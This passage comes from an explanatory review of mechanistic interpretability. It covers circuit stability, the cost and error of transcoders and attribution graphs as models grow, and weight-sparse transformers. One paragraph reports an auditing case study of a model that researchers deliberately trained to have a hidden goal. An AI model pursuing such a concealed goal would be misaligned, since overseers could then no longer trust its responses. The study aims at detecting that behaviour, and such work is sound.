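These results may mean that the mechanism is stable and the methods are noisy. The copying experiment supports this. The best-understood part of the copying mechanism, in which heads that attend to the previous token feed induction heads, was 85% to 100% the same across conditions. The connections that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend diffusely or to the first token.

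On the other reading, a circuit is one of many compressed descriptions of the model, and the standard tests don't favour any particular one. Méloux and colleagues' results support this reading more directly, and they also limit what the copying experiment can establish. Showing that 75 circuits are interchangeable is a reason to treat them as one mechanism, but several algorithms might fit that mechanism, and the experiment doesn't determine which one it carries out.

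Both readings are probably right. The model is redundant, so it contains several equally good circuits, and which one a search finds depends on the sample, the scoring method and the order of testing. A claim about a group of heads and its role is therefore safer than a claim about an individual arrow, which might disappear if someone ran the search again.

But some of the variation is meaningful. Franco and colleagues found that heads in the IOI circuit receive systematically different signals depending on the order of the names, and the heads that Zhang and colleagues restored explain specific wrong answers. To tell meaningful variation from noise, researchers can repeat the search on fresh samples and test each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. In the copying experiment, keeping only the connections that appeared in most of the repeated runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage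 points.

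## Do the assumptions hold in larger models?

Much of the evidence on circuit diagrams comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind researchers studied in 2023, has 5,120 heads in 80 layers. Testing every pair of heads for interactions would take about 10,300 experiments in GPT-2 small and 13.1 million in Chinchilla. A transcoder's errors can also build up over more layers in a deeper model. A more capable model presumably uses more concepts, so the transcoder needs more features to cover them.

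Other difficulties come from how people build and use current models. In a long text, an attention head divides its attention among more positions. Some models are mixtures of experts, in which an MLP layer consists of many sub-networks and a router picks a few for each token. A diagram of such a model has to either explain the router's choice or take it as given, as attribution graphs do with attention patterns. Models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, whereas an attribution graph explains a single token.

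### Reconstruction error in two models

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for two models of different sizes. The table compares the largest transcoder for each.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Tokens used in training | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

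Haiku's error is almost twice the 18-layer model's, even though its transcoder has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token. Both differences should reduce the error, so the larger model seems harder to reproduce. But two models can't establish a trend, and the difference in error may partly reflect training data. The 18-layer model's transcoder was trained only on pretraining text, while Haiku's was also trained on fine-tuning data. In both models, larger transcoders had lower errors, so a larger transcoder for Haiku would probably narrow the gap.

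The compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder grows quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3,800 chip-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, about 18 times the 210 they estimate for one with 2 billion, though the model is only 4.5 times as large. This is partly because they assume more features and more training text for the larger model. Depth also adds to the compute, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. With the same number of features, the ratio of a cross-layer transcoder's decoder parameters to those of per-layer transcoders is about half the number of layers, or roughly 9 for a model with 18 layers and 40 for one with 80.

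A higher error doesn't always make a graph harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues presented their addition study on Haiku because its patterns were clearer than the smaller model's, though both showed the same structure. They also found that Haiku's features were often more abstract. A small model may be easier to reproduce, but if it performs the task badly, it may still be a worse place to look for a clear mechanism.

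Shabalin and Piotrowski compared four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the late layers, the share of transcoder features that closely match a single neuron rose with model size, from 5.9% to 8.9%, 15.6% and then 37.1%. They attribute the overall rise to the fixed size of the transcoders. A larger model has more neurons, so copies of neurons fill more of the transcoder's dictionary, which hasn't grown. To test whether larger models compute differently, researchers would have to increase the size of the dictionary along with the model.

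### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues' companion study examines Haiku, which dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time of the study. They report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify precisely, and whether an insight is satisfying is a matter of judgement. The figure covers only one model, so we can't tell from it whether graphs become less useful as models grow.

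The researchers' published case studies are all successes, which they describe as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. A success rate of a quarter is workable for this purpose, because a researcher can skip prompts that give unreadable graphs and test the readable graphs with interventions. The low success rate is a much bigger problem for someone who has to explain one particular answer, such as an investigator looking into a harmful response.

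Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on a problem of this kind, in a case study of a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. They report that their methods can sometimes reveal worrying reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses. The "sometimes" matters because an auditor also needs to know how to interpret a graph that shows nothing worrying.

Their study of poetry shows why that is hard to know. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the word that will end the second line are often active before that line begins. In one example, features for "rabbit" were active on the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and suppressing or replacing the planned word changed how the next line ended. But they found such features in only about half the poems. In the others, either the model didn't plan the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature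 for the planned word, and they couldn't tell which.

### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues had studied component circuits in a large model earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They looked at how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice questions. They chose this task partly because smaller models can't do it. On a standard test, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version picked it 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller version got 32% when they scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. They tried to explain how Chinchilla connects an answer to its letter, and left aside how it knows the answer.

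They first calculated how much each head and MLP layer contributed directly to the correct letter's logit. Of 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When they patched all 45 from one prompt into another with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave the first prompt's answer. The usual methods can therefore find a small set of important components even in a model this size.

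But these components are only the last part of the circuit. A head in layer 24, for example, matters mainly because it moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it in their queries to find the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues traced a few earlier steps of this kind and described their full diagram as a hypothesis.

The components' effects also didn't seem to simply add up. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them and let the rest of the model respond. The researchers had no satisfying explanation, but suspected that later layers weaken logits that are too strong. They also suspected backup behaviour when some results for individual letters didn't fit the others. Both suspected mechanisms resemble the self-repair that other researchers have measured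 in small models, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't measure how much of the discrepancy it caused.

Normalisation might cause less trouble in a larger model, because each component makes up a smaller part of the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching one component usually changed the final divisor very little, since the last few layers contribute most of the stream's length. But even a small change in the divisor can offset much of a component's effect, as it does in self-repair.

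They then examined the heads that attend to the correct letter. Three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to preserve its effect on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the loss. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of the letters A to D. A diagram that labels these dimensions "second option" would therefore be correct for the original questions but partly wrong for the new ones.

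Chinchilla may also do this task differently from Haiku. Kamath and colleagues found that in Haiku, a constant part of the query draws some heads to correct answers. Lieberum and colleagues found that in Chinchilla, this part carried almost no information about which letter was right. The two teams used different methods and prompts, so the contrast isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that a circuit found in one large model applies to another.

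### The largest models with published graphs

Researchers have drawn transcoder graphs for open models much larger than the early examples, which had 2 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Drawing a graph takes seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest, so most of the compute goes into training the transcoders. To save memory, the method traces inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features.

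Graphs made of neurons don't require training transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) reports running neuron-based circuit tracing on Qwen3 32B. It also traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for 10,000 mathematics prompts in about six hours on four graphics processors. At this speed, researchers can compare a mechanism across thousands of prompts, which the early attribution graph studies couldn't do by hand.

Shabalin and Piotrowski drew a neuron graph for Gemma 3 27B to find neurons involved in expressions of distress. They then used a language model to keep only those with an interpretable connection to apology or distress. The result shows that a large model has relevant neurons that people can understand, but not what share of the behaviour those neurons explain, because the filter removed neurons that were hard to interpret regardless of how much they contributed.

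*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about size and reports circuits for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method groups related features into clusters, uses a trained network to choose promising clusters, then searches inside those. Uddin, Alam and Pasha measure success as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

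| Model | Task | Nodes | Edges | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Modular arithmetic | 49 | 341 | 0.97 |
| Llama-7B | Modular arithmetic | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | Modular arithmetic | 347 | 8,923 | 0.82 |
| Llama-7B | Common-sense reasoning | 734 | 18,456 | 0.74 |

If these numbers are right, circuits get larger and less accurate as models grow. Uddin and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the model's accuracy. None of their circuits for models above 1.4 billion parameters meets that standard, and none of their circuits for natural language tasks does either. They also acknowledge that a person may not be able to interpret a circuit with 347 nodes.

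There are good reasons not to rely on the paper's numbers. The method leaves out attention, which matters a great deal for one of the tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to. The "transcoders" learn to reproduce a layer's activations from those same activations, so they are closer to autoencoders. The dictionary for Llama-70B has 65,536 features, compared with 30 million for Haiku, and 15–20% of the variance remains unexplained. The paper gives two running times for Llama-70B, 28,400 seconds (about eight hours) and 28.4 hours. The code and the circuits are available only on request, so other researchers can't easily check them.

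The evidence on mixtures of experts is about individual neurons rather than circuits. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, neurons in ordinary models scored close to zero, but those in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, matched the right phrase 20.1% of the time. They point out that mixtures of experts have many more neurons. Neurons might therefore be better units for a circuit diagram in some large models than in small ones. But they don't explain why the router selected particular experts, and a diagram without that explanation could miss an important part of the computation.

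### One token at a time

Long texts are a problem even if the model is small. Suppose 235 features are active on each token, as in Haiku. A 20-token prompt then has 4,700 active features, and a 5,000-token text has about 1.2 million. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the length, so the longer text has about 62,500 times as many possible edges.

In practice, researchers limit the prompt's length, the number of features or both. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by Gemma-2 2B is correct, skips any prompt longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features. To study distress in Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski started from a three-turn conversation in which a user keeps rejecting the model's answers to impossible puzzles. They condensed it into a single turn to save tokens, then used steering to produce the distress.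 For long prompts, researchers can also start from the output and trace inputs only for the most influential nodes found so far, as Ameisen and colleagues describe. Any node they haven't traced counts as an error, so the graph takes less computation to build but explains less.

Another obstacle, besides computing power, is that the graph for a given token treats all earlier tokens as inputs, including those the model wrote. In the poetry example, the graph for "rabbit" traces the word back to the plan on the line break, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving" in between. Each of those words would need its own graph.

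The same applies to an answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Its graph might accurately show that the model copied the answer from its last line of reasoning, but that wouldn't be very helpful. To explain the answer, a researcher would have to find the earlier tokens at which the model settled on it, draw graphs for those, and work out how they connect. Models also usually choose each token at random according to its probability. A graph can explain why a token was likely, but not why the model wrote that token instead of another likely one.

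In their overview of the field, Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from several prompts to recover a general algorithm. This would help show whether a mechanism holds across similar prompts, but a chain of reasoning needs graphs joined in sequence, where the output of one computation becomes an input to the next.

### What gets worse and what is unmeasured

Circuit diagrams clearly take more resources to produce for larger models and longer texts. The share of MLP computation that transcoders miss probably rises too, given the resources researchers have used so far. It is much less clear whether the assumptions about attention and additivity become less accurate.

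There is some direct evidence that additivity holds less well in larger models, since noising and denoising agreed less in some larger GPT-2 models than in GPT-2 small. But even the largest GPT-2 model is far smaller than Chinchilla, and Lieberum and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Running it wouldn't take an unusual amount of compute. For one pair of prompts, measuring the interaction for every head in a model of Chinchilla's size would take 10,242 runs, two for each head and two shared by all the heads.

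Published examples show that frozen attention patterns hide important steps in both small and large models, but not whether this happens on a larger share of prompts as models grow. To measure that, researchers could draw graphs for several models in one family on the same random prompts and record how often an intervention on attention changes the answer. They would need to scale the transcoders with the models, or they would again be measuring the effect of a fixed budget.

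### Can we build models that fit the diagrams?

Another approach is to train models whose parts are simple enough to draw. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, at each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

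The nodes in the resulting diagrams are individual neurons, entries in the residual stream, and single dimensions of a head's queries, keys and values. The edges are the nonzero weights. These diagrams need no transcoder, so they have no error nodes, and they can show why a head attends where it does.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right token) with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed performance on the task.

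In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The diagram therefore shows both what information the head copies and why it attends to the opening mark.

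A second circuit closes nested lists. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that the other tokens in a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket when it should close two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the diagram, because the prediction was about inputs outside the original task.

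Even so, these are favourable cases. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Their diagram of the bracket circuit omits 11 attention dimensions and 48 neurons that they treated as redundant. In the more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Draye and colleagues showed with a 7-billion-parameter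 model that making only the attention patterns sparse takes far less computing power, but this leaves the MLP layers unchanged.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense comparison model. This suggests that sparse models are interpretable beyond a few hand-picked tasks. But one weight can be part of many circuits, so people would still need to work out how the weights combine.

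Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

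One proposal for frontier models is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, so that it doesn't have to reproduce everything the large model can do. However, the sparse model would then be a replacement model, like those built from transcoders, and researchers would again have to test whether it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original.
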